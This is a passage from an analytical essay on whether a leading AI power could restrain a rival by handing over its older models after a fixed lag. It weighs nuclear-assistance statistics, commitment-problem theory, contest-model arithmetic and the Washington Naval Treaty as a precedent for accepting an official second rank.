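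Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the risk that a state without the bomb will acquire it. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711 percent, to about eight times as high. States that want a bomb are also the most likely to look for help, so part of this increase could come from their wanting a bomb rather than from the help. When he restricted the comparison to 18 states that had a weapons programme, the increase was still 338 percent. This second estimate is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent range from barely any increase to seventeen times the risk.

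He also compared recipients with similar states that had received nothing, and found a larger effect, roughly thirteenfold. But every version of the analysis depends on the same three successes. The result stays statistically significant if any one of them is left out, but not if any two are.

The reasons he gives for the effect are directly relevant to AI. A recipient can skip design stages because it has a working design, and it saves money and makes fewer mistakes. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed at one after another, whereas Pakistan had Chinese technicians who stayed until its enrichment plant was fully operational. Model weights arrive without technicians, which should make them harder to learn from. On the other hand, an AI model, unlike a centrifuge, can answer questions from the engineers trying to run it.

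In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor adds to the risk.

Kroenig, by contrast, had found that foreign help with building reactors was negatively associated with getting the bomb, significantly so in some versions of the test. He suggested that countries may be willing to give up the chance of a weapon in exchange for help with research and energy. If so, this is the kind of substitution a leader in AI would hope for.

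*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) makes the fullest case for that possibility. Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes, year by year, from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor in operation had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction are also counted, the figures reverse, to 0.51 percent with an energy programme and 0.20 percent without, but that difference shrinks and is far from statistically significant once he controls for wealth and industry. Among states that did seek nuclear weapons, four of nine with an energy programme acquired them, compared with three of eight without.

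Miller accepts that power programmes make a bomb technically easier, but he gives political reasons for the missing effect. A power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies something to watch. American assessments underestimated weapons programmes 15 percent of the time where there was an energy programme and 52 percent where there was not. A power programme also gives suppliers something to withhold. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American nuclear demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon generate half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. These are easy cases, as Miller says himself, because both countries also relied on American protection, whereas China does not.

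His study only partly answers Fuhrmann, because it deals with power programmes, and many states that signed cooperation agreements never built a power reactor. It does not test Kroenig's claim about enrichment and plutonium. The two findings are compatible, because help with making bomb material contributes to a weapon, while help with generating electricity can create a dependence that holds the recipient back.

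It is unclear how far to trust any of these numbers. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that there are so few cases, and so much secrecy, that small changes in how researchers classify events can change the results. In Miller's data, for example, counting North Korea as having had an energy programme moves the success rates from 44 and 38 percent to 50 and 29 percent. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree with a review by Mark Bell that found no variable that consistently explains or predicts which states go nuclear. I would give little weight to Kroenig's 711 percent figure, and the direction of his result seems believable to me only because the mechanism is so plain.

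Access to an AI model through a service resembles reactor fuel, which the recipient needs for as long as the reactor runs, while the model's weights are more like an enrichment plant. Nuclear suppliers could sell a reactor and refuse to sell an enrichment plant. An AI developer can't separate uses as cleanly, because the same model that helps run a hospital also writes training software, and whoever holds the weights can remove restrictions on its use.

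### Soviet help for China's bomb

The Soviet Union's help to China is the nuclear case closest to lagged sharing, because the recipient soon became the supplier's rival. By 1955, China had decided to build a bomb. In October 1957, Moscow agreed to help and promised a sample weapon. From 1958 to 1960, according to Kroenig, it supplied key components for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. One Soviet motive was fear that the United States would attack China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958.

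The alliance was already failing. In June 1959 Moscow refused to deliver the sample weapon, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. China continued alone and tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years later.

Kroenig, relying on John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb*, says the Soviet help contributed to that test. He does not estimate how many years it saved, and any estimate would be partly guesswork, since China had to complete the plants and design the weapon after the Soviet experts left. The help was clearly an input to China's own program, because China wanted its own bomb both before the help began and after it stopped. The Soviets withdrew too late to undo what Chinese technicians had learned.

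The case does not show how China would have responded to a dependable guarantee, because Moscow never promised to keep China's arsenal within a set distance behind its own, and within two years it broke the promise it did make.

### Computing power, talent and aim

Whether a received model mainly replaces the follower's research or feeds it depends first on how much of the follower's research costs go to computing. A model can do the work of programmers and research assistants, but it cannot replace chips. Suppose chips and electricity make up 70 percent of those costs. Even if the received model did everything else for free, the cost of research would fall only to 0.7, and with a floor of 36 the follower's effort would be about 23, slightly below its level of 25 before the offer. If computing made up only half of the costs, the same model could raise effort to about 32.

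A follower short of chips therefore has less to gain from extra research labour, and it must also use some of its chips to run the received model. If the leader provided the model as a service instead, the leader's data centres would do the computing. Good training data and better methods can reduce the computing a training run needs, so they are worth most to a follower with little computing power. A leader worried about speeding up Chinese research should probably worry more about such data and methods than about the code its old models would write.

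A country needs skilled researchers to learn anything from a set of weights, but one that already has plenty of researchers gains less from a model that imitates them. The nuclear data, at least, suggest that a recipient's existing capacity matters more than the help it receives. In Kroenig's estimates, having a substantial industrial base multiplied the risk of getting the bomb by about 31, compared with eight for sensitive nuclear assistance. China has both a large industrial base and many skilled researchers.

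The follower's aim may matter most. In 1971, France helped Japan with technology for extracting plutonium, broadly the same kind that the Soviet Union had given China, but Japan has never built a bomb. It had American protection and a public that opposed nuclear weapons. Its nuclear industry also had much to lose. Miller recounts that after North Korea's test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even considering a weapon because it might harm their plans for reprocessing fuel.

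Chinese companies that built their businesses on shared American models could similarly lobby to keep the supply open, but Chinese laboratories that want to overtake the United States would use the same models to do so sooner. China has both groups, and once the United States has delivered the weights, Beijing decides which to favour.

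## Can a promise of second place remove the fear of permanent subordination?

A follower may also race out of fear. It might accept second place if that were safe, but it cannot know what the leader would do with a decisive advantage, or whether it would get another chance to catch up. Lagged sharing addresses this fear because a leader that keeps handing over its older models cannot pull far ahead. But the follower has to believe that the leader will keep doing so even when it becomes a real sacrifice.

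### Why a rising state's promises fail

The standard account of this problem comes from the study of war. War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes don't is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its weaker rival well, but nobody can enforce that promise later, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the danger lies in large, fast shifts of power, because the rising state cannot offer enough now to make up for what its rival will lose later.

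Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, share a resource that yields 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side 100, and the winner takes whatever is left of the resource. This year the declining state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 400 to it (half of 1,000, minus the cost of the war). Next year its chance will drop to 10 percent. Fighting would then bring it 90 on average, less than the war would cost, so it could no longer credibly threaten war and the rising state could keep everything. The most the rising state can give it today is this year's 100. The declining state therefore fights, even though an equal split every year would have given each side 500.

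If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 45 percent and then stays there, fighting next year will be worth 305. The rising state will have to leave the declining state at least that much next year, and can add this year's 100 for a total of 405, which is just enough to keep the peace. Neither state misjudges anything in either version. The bargain fails in the first version because power shifts too fast.

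### The leader will be most tempted when the follower is most exposed

While the two states are close, a leader has good reasons to keep sharing. If it stops, the follower can race harder, spy more or refuse to cooperate on trade and safety, and all the leader gains is sole use of some ageing models. As the leader nears a decisive advantage, stopping becomes more attractive because the lead it protects is worth far more. Retaliation also matters less, because the leader will soon be too strong for the follower to hurt it much. At some point the gain from stopping exceeds the harm from retaliation. The follower can see this coming, so it discounts the promise from the first day. It also knows that Moscow ended its nuclear aid to China early, for much smaller reasons.

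Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a closely related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. They call the difficulty just described the power shift problem. Reputation, the usual remedy, works poorly here. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments can only punish a state that still needs to deal with them. Patell and Guest add that intentions also change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. A sharing promise would therefore have to survive changes of administration in Washington.

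Lagged sharing has an advantage over a promise not to attack, which a follower cannot test until the attack comes. If a model fails to arrive on the agreed date, the follower will notice at once and have some time to react before the gap becomes dangerous, though how much time depends on how fast the leader is moving. It also keeps any weights the leader has already delivered.

In the contest model, when the leader exerts 25 units of effort, the follower exerts 25 without an offer and 15 with a guaranteed floor worth 36. If the leader has only an even chance of keeping its promise, the floor is worth 18. The stakes are then 82, and the follower's best effort is √(25 × 82) − 25, or about 20.

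| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Value of the floor | Follower's effort | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 15 | 45 |
| 75% | 27 | 18 | 40 |
| 50% | 18 | 20 | 34 |
| 25% | 9 | 23 | 30 |
| 0% | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If the leader is equally likely to break its promise in every future, halving the follower's trust roughly halves its restraint. But a leader is most likely to break its promise in the futures where the follower needs it most. Suppose the leader gains a decisive advantage in half of all futures, and the floor is worth 60 to the follower in those futures and 12 in the others, for an average of 36. If the leader keeps its word only when it has no decisive advantage, it still keeps its word half the time, but the floor's expected value falls to 6. The follower's effort is then about 23.5, hardly less than with no offer.

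Doubt does even more to weaken a conditional offer, in which the follower gets the floor only if it stays out of the race. Racing with no offer was worth 25 to the follower, so a conditional floor of 36 is better only if the follower thinks the leader is at least 70 percent likely to honour it. This assumes that once the follower has closed its programme, it cannot restart it in time, so a broken promise leaves it with nothing.

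### A fixed lag buys less as progress speeds up

The leader could also keep its promise and still leave the follower dangerously far behind. The lag is measured in months, but the follower's security depends on the gap in capabilities. In the notation used earlier, that gap is *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *L*), the progress the leader has made during the lag. If progress speeds up, the gap grows even though *L* stays the same.

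The table assumes that AI advanced at a steady pace until now and that its pace will double every six months from here. It measures the gap in months of progress at today's pace. The last column shows how short the lag would have to become to keep the gap at six of these months.

| Time from now | Gap with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at six |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 6 months |
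| 6 months | 9 | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | 17 | 1.6 months |
| 18 months | 35 | 24 days |
| 24 months | 69 | 12 days |

After two years, a leader that had never missed a delivery would be almost six years ahead by today's measure. The doubling time is only an assumption, but many people in the field expect progress to accelerate. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes AI as entering a period of "great acceleration", partly because developers increasingly use AI to build AI.

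The obvious remedy is to define the lag by capability instead of time, so that the leader shares each model once its own capabilities exceed that model's by a set amount. On the table's assumptions, the leader would have to agree now that in late 2028 it will hand over each model within two weeks. A lead would be worth most then, so the commitment problem would return in a more severe form. A follower would be wise to ask for such a clause but not to rely on it.

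Acceleration is not a reason to refuse the offer, because a follower that stayed eight months behind by its own efforts would be worse off after two years, with a gap of 84.

### What could a leader do with a lead of a year?

The fear of second place depends on how much power a lead confers, and experts disagree widely about that. Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation, and that such a lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead and set the rules for AI. In the other, they have left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have used American computing power to help them catch up to or near the frontier.

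Anthropic argues that time matters because a government could deploy a new capability within weeks, for instance to guide swarms of drones or find weaknesses in software. It also argues that better AI would speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in models would spread to other technologies. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like this, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had it.

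A Chinese official could draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. With a twelve-month lag, China would face each new American capability for a year before receiving it. Twelve months is also the low end of the lead that Anthropic wants the United States to reach, so the offer would guarantee China roughly the position that a leading American company has recommended putting it in. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms whose chips it wants to restrict, which is a reason to treat its estimate of the benefits with some care. It does not claim that a lead would settle anything permanently, and it expects the contest to continue without a finish line.

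The stronger claim, that the first state to build superintelligence wins outright, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival would depend on who got there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him for the clearest statement of the view it opposes. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

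Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would allow complete domination of the losers. If it would not, losing is much less frightening, because other nations could resist the winner, at least jointly, and might eventually catch up. They also present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of these scores is meaningful, but the order is enough to show that a guarantee of second place must raise the follower's 0 above 2, so that it would rather let the leader race alone than join in. If the leader breaks its promise, the follower's score falls back to 0.

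In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that no AI is likely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for instance, is very hard to invade despite its tiny economy. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never test. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out smuggled bombs.

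China has a far larger nuclear arsenal than North Korea, so on this argument its survival is already secure without an American promise. Fearon does think AI could lead to smaller defeats. It could help a state seize disputed territory, and better targeting in particular could matter in a fight over Taiwan. An American lead in cyber operations could also disable an opponent's military communications, at least temporarily. But he doubts that such advantages would let one nuclear power coerce another on its most vital interests.

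If he is right, the commitment problem also becomes smaller. A leader that could not dominate China anyway would gain less by cutting off access to its models, so its promise to share them would be easier to believe. But China would also have less to fear, so the promise would do less to reassure it. Lagged sharing is therefore most credible when the follower needs it least. This weakens the proposal, though it could still help in intermediate cases, where a lead would be valuable but not overwhelming.

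### Would the follower strike before it is too late?

In Fearon's and Powell's theory, a state that expects to become helpless may fight while it still can. For AI, this would mean attacking the leader's programme before it produced a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the researchers as possible targets. The means range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missiles. He stresses that beliefs matter more than facts, because a government that wrongly expects to lose everything has as much reason to attack as one that is right.

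In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assesses a 2025 argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who predict that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone. He roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence and nobody else had anything similar. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60 percent chance that it would launch attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, which makes the chance of both 42 percent. He also estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, so the chance of the whole sequence is about 25 percent.

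These are one researcher's judgements about unprecedented events, and others disagree sharply. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors are at the high end of the range of opinion on the danger of preventive conflict, and work by Zachary Burdette and others is at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival.

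Still, Delaney points out that no single threshold makes one state supreme, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. A floor based on lagged sharing would aim to keep China's AI that close, if the lag were short enough. If it halved the chance that China expected disempowerment, the chance of serious attacks would fall from 42 to 21 percent. Mueller's three strategies for preventing attacks are to defend against them, to threaten retaliation, and to reassure and reward the other side, and technology-sharing agreements belong to the third.

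Mueller suggests that China could be content to follow closely behind and let the Americans build AGI first, because it expects to make better use of the technology. In that case, Beijing may not be considering an attack at all, since an attack would damage the research it planned to copy. A state with that strategy would find lagged sharing very attractive, but it would probably accept the offer as an easier way to do what it already does and give up little in return.

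The possibility of an attack also gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Even a leader close to a decisive advantage would take a risk by stopping deliveries if the follower might respond by sabotaging the leader's data centres. This is a dangerous way to enforce a bargain, and it works only if the follower would notice the breach in time and its threat is believable.

### Tying the leader's hands

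Patell and Guest look for safer ways to make promises hold. A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word is more useful than a sacrifice the leader makes whatever it does later, because a state planning to defect would make that sacrifice too, to gain time. One of their proposals is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its commitment. Money would be a poor deposit, since a sum that hurts today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Computer chips might work better. The United States could install many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

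The leader might be able to recover its chips by force, but it would have to act against the host country and its rival at once. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such ideas are far outside normal national security policy and that the US government is very unlikely to agree to them now.

Under lagged sharing, the leader could place each new model's weights in escrow as soon as the model was finished, and the custodian would release them to the follower when the lag expired. Suppose the lag is six months and the leader stops cooperating in January. Without escrow, the follower has the previous July's model and receives nothing more. With escrow, it keeps receiving models until July, when it gets the last one deposited in January. The follower learns of the breach when deposits stop in January, so it has six months to respond before its supply runs out.

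Escrow would not force the leader to keep depositing models. It would also put the world's most valuable models in one place, which a leader worried about theft would be unlikely to welcome. The follower would need some way to check that the deposits were genuine and that the leader was not hiding a better model.

Another proposal is to build the promise into the AI. Patell and Guest consider training American models to respect the sovereignty of other states, so that they would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Delaney suggests something similar, but would also have the models block attempts to build a successor without the safeguard. But developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone holding the weights can easily remove such training. A foreign government would also struggle to verify that the models had these safeguards.

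Patell and Guest still think restraint becomes more feasible under realistic uncertainty. China does not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. A promise does not have to remove every doubt to keep China from taking desperate measures, and it does not have to last forever if China expects to recover its position within a few years. But it is easier for a promise to prevent an attack than to slow a research programme. In the contest model, a follower that trusts the leader three times out of four still puts in 18 units of effort.

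### Deals that do not leave China second

Some proposals try to avoid a lasting second place altogether. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently behind. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and should use that threat to obtain a deal that restrains both sides. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, they called for international collaboration instead of a race (*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*).

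The threat to hold China further and further back is meant to change what it expects if it refuses a mutual deal. A state that thinks it can catch up has little reason to freeze its position, but it may prefer a deal to falling further behind. Export controls on chips would be the obvious way to carry out the threat.

A threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it, so the commitment problem applies here too. Once China had slowed down, the United States could keep the controls anyway, and China would be less able to respond. If Washington carried out the threat, it would speed up the shift of power that makes preventive action tempting. Beijing has already rejected a public proposal that combined the two policies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and Washington to withhold advanced chips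 from China. Beijing called it a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing was responding publicly to a company executive, and it might answer a private offer from the American government differently.

American policy is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects policy to fall somewhere in between. A rival can't easily evaluate a threat or a promise from a government that hasn't decided which it prefers.

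"Mutual" is also ambiguous. If both states slowed by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead and China would have agreed to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. A common ceiling, which neither state may exceed, would let China draw level. In a short forum post, alesziegler considers an equal ceiling far more likely than a deal in which China accepts a lower one, but this is an opinion without special evidence. The leader would give up its lead under an equal ceiling, which may explain why no such deal is close. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a telephone-style "incident line" for AI emergencies, a two-month extension of their trade truce and another meeting. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded that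 neither government intended to slow down.

Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes furthest in addressing the fear of permanent subordination. It combines open research, a verified ban on rapid automated AI research, and an effort to keep gains reversible so that a temporary advantage does not become permanent. In Powell's terms, it would stop power from shifting, so China would not have to trust an American promise about how the United States would behave once dominant.

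The plan replaces that promise with other commitments that are also hard to keep. If everyone knows the best methods, a state that secretly breaks the ban can start from the frontier and might gain a large lead within months. The United States would be giving up its present lead for a ban it had not yet seen work. If the ban failed, it could tighten its controls again, but it could not withdraw the methods from Chinese researchers who had read them, or from other countries and private groups that might have done so. Publication alone would not make the two states equal either. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With the same methods and far fewer chips, China would still be behind, so the plan depends on limiting what the leader does with its chips.

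Defenders of lagged sharing can reply that it asks much less of both governments than a global ban or an equal ceiling would, and that a bounded gap is still better for the follower than an unbounded one. In the contest model, the offer raises the follower's expected payoff from 25 to 34 even with only an even chance that the leader will keep its word, so the follower should accept. But to get that 34, the follower takes the shared AI models and still puts in 20 units of effort, four-fifths of what it did before.

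## Would a rival accept being officially second?

So far, the floor's value in the contest model has represented safety and income. A state may also race for status, which older AI models cannot give it. A public promise of second place could make this problem worse, because a follower that accepts it would be publicly agreeing to rank second.

### What rank adds to the contest

Larson and Shevchenko (2010) argue in *Status Seekers* that the wish to restore great-power status has shaped Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the end of the Cold War. The repression at Tiananmen Square had damaged China's standing, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had damaged Russia's. They draw on social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their groups to compare well with others. On their account, a state can raise its rank by copying high-ranking states to join their club (mobility),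 by matching or beating them at what they are already admired for (competition), or by getting others to admire something else (creativity). In AI, only competition requires the best model. A state could instead make its name with cheap models that anyone can use, or with robots.

In *Fighting for Status*, Jonathan Renshon finds that states with less recognition than their strength would suggest are more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and that starting and winning them raises a state's standing for years. He also ran experiments on how people respond to threats to their status. A review by H-Diplo/ISSF notes that the response depended partly on the person's disposition. How much China values rank may therefore depend on who governs it.

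Steven Ward uses the term "status immobility" for a state's belief that the established powers will never grant it the rank it deserves, whatever it does. In *Steven Ward. Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), a published discussion of his book, he explains that this belief makes cooperation hard for moderates to defend at home and so helps hardliners. Larson and Shevchenko expect a state to turn to competition, such as an arms race, when it cannot join the group of leading powers, but Ward replies that the competition often starts much earlier. Germany began acquiring battleships and colonies for status in the 1890s, almost two decades before its leaders gave up on British recognition. Ward argues that losing hope of recognition adds a wish to reject the rules and institutions of the existing order.

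A fixed lag with no end date could look like a permanent ceiling of this kind. If Ward is right, the main danger is that China would leave the arrangement and any safety rules attached to it, and a lesser danger is that it would race harder.

In the contest model, a floor worth 36 cut the stakes from 100 to 64 and the follower's effort from 25 to 15. If coming second under an official agreement also brings a loss of rank that the follower values at 36, the loss cancels the floor, so the stakes return to 100 and the follower's effort to 25.

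The follower might instead feel the loss of rank as soon as it signs, whoever wins later. Its expected payoff from accepting then falls from 45 to 9, below the 25 it would get by refusing, so it refuses and again exerts an effort of 25. It would refuse whenever the loss of rank lowered its payoff by more than 20.

A follower that values being first regardless of any offer behaves differently. If being first is worth an extra 36 to it, its stakes were already 136 before the offer, and its effort was about 33. The floor lowers that effort to 25. Lagged sharing can therefore still restrain a rival that wants to win for the sake of rank, but not one that finds the offer itself humiliating.

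The leader has some control over how its offer affects the rival's status. The Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief based on Larson and Shevchenko's article, argues that China and Russia are more likely to contribute to global governance when they expect it to raise their prestige. A quiet transfer, or an exchange in which Chinese companies also gave something to American ones, would draw less attention to China's lower rank than a public promise of outdated models.

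### Japan accepts 60 percent

The closest precedent for an official second rank is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. According to EBSCO, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Under the resulting 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies, Japan agreed to 60 percent of the American total.

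Japan's naval planners had insisted on 70 percent of the American tonnage because they thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one (Oh 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*). With 70 percent, Japan would face an American fleet 43 percent larger than its own, too small a margin for an attack. With 60 percent, it would face one 67 percent larger, which was enough, so by the planners' rule the ten points in dispute decided whether Japan could defend itself.

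Japan also had recent reasons to resent the Western powers. In 1919 it had asked for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant, and US President Woodrow Wilson had imposed a unanimity rule to make sure the proposal failed.

Japan nevertheless accepted. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, agreed to 60 percent if Britain and the United States would limit the defences of their bases in the western Pacific. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, consented because he expected Congress to refuse to fund major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Without such bases, the larger American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio.

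Japan also saved money. It had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight cruisers, none more than eight years old, and Kato admitted in December 1921 that Japan was having great difficulty paying for it and could not match further American building. He added that only the United States could lend Japan money. The military share of Japanese government spending fell from 47.8 percent in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930. The treaty also made the American fleet smaller, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that this made it less of a threat to Japan.

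Oh argues that Japan's leaders also gained status by accepting the lower ratio. They wanted the world to count Japan among the most advanced powers, and they thought a seat beside Britain and the United States would help more than extra battleships. The United States helped by offering to scrap far more tonnage than Japan. Participants in a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) thought this show of fairness had encouraged Japan to cooperate. Japanese delegates wrote home that the Americans had taken care not to hurt their feelings or honour.

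Japan got a better bargain in 1922 than lagged sharing would offer China. The leader limited its own fleet and let Japan be the stronger naval power in its own region. A leader that shares old AI models keeps its newest model and remains free to build a better one. Japan's acceptance therefore suggests that a state may accept being officially second, but it is only weak evidence that China would accept lagged sharing.

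### From London to the withdrawal

Japanese naval opinion was split from the start. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to the minister, called the American proposal outrageous and considered anything below 70 percent dangerous and insulting to Japan. The minister conceded that this was quite proper from a purely naval point of view, but thought good relations with Britain and America mattered more to Japan's security. He had enough authority to prevail, and he became prime minister a few months later. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how opposition to the limits grew during the 1920s, especially in the Naval General Staff, while the Navy Ministry supported them.

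In 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration. Mukherjee (2022), in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, treats the ban as a turning point because it convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never see Japan as an equal. Oh disagrees because Japan stayed in the treaty and went on negotiating over further limits at Geneva in 1927. In September 1928 the navy's own committee on arms limitation reported that most of the navy still thought the treaty system had benefited Japan. The treaty's opponents had expected war with the United States since before the ban.

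At the London Naval Conference of 1930, the three largest naval powers extended the limits to smaller warships. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also barred replacement capital ships until the end of 1936. It allowed Japan about 69 percent as much tonnage as the United States in the smaller classes overall, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the class Japan's navy cared about most. The Japanese public was pleased, and on 19 June 1930 a crowd at Tokyo Station greeted the returning negotiators as heroes.

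Within four years the Japanese government was demanding parity. The Great Depression had discredited the politicians who stood for balanced budgets and cooperation with the West, and in 1931 the army had seized Manchuria. In 1932 ultranationalists murdered a former finance minister, and then military officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out moderate senior officers in 1933 and 1934.

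Preliminary talks for another conference began in London in October 1934. One possible compromise would have given Japan an equal limit on paper if it agreed not to build up to that limit. Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated Japan's terms in 1930, rejected the idea because the Japanese people would see it as "a perpetuation of naval inferiority". A rival state might likewise reject an AI agreement that used careful wording to disguise its second place.

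On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which would lapse after 31 December 1936 (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. The American reply, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), defended equality of security, rather than equality of armaments, as the proper aim. Lagged sharing rests on a similar idea, since it tries to make the follower safe without making it equal.

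### Was it really about rank?

Matsudaira told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the ratio came from resentment of the immigration ban. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as a smoke screen. Scholars still disagree along similar lines. In a discussion of Ward's book, Kanti Bajpai explains that the dispute is hard to settle because a battleship or an aircraft carrier brings both security and prestige, so the decision to build one doesn't show which a government wanted.

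There is a serious case that Japan left the Washington naval system for security reasons. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that leaving was a rational choice for the navy because arms control endangered national security by the mid-1930s. It blames weak civilian control for letting the navy impose its view on the government. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador, gave another reason two days before Japan gave notice. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934), he wrote that Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the United States would never build all the ships the treaty allowed. The United States was now building them, so Japan's actual position was about to worsen under the same ratio.

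Grew also saw wounded pride. He described the Japanese as extremely sensitive, and noted that the press claimed Japan could not defend itself without parity while boasting that its navy could easily beat the American one. He guessed that Japan would not start a naval race and would eventually compromise, because the army and navy already took about 47 percent of the budget. Instead, Japan built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy.

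The timing suggests that rank was not the whole explanation. Japan's ratio in capital ships was as low in 1922 as in 1934, and the worst insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet the break came only after the Depression and the murders. The navy also stirred up some of the public anger. *Return to great power competition* describes a publicity campaign in which the navy, from mid-1933, put its case directly to the public. Most likely, resentment over rank gave the hardliners a good argument throughout, and they won with it once the people who used to answer it had lost power or been killed. Ward claims only that status explains certain turns towards rejecting the international order, not most of what Japan did.

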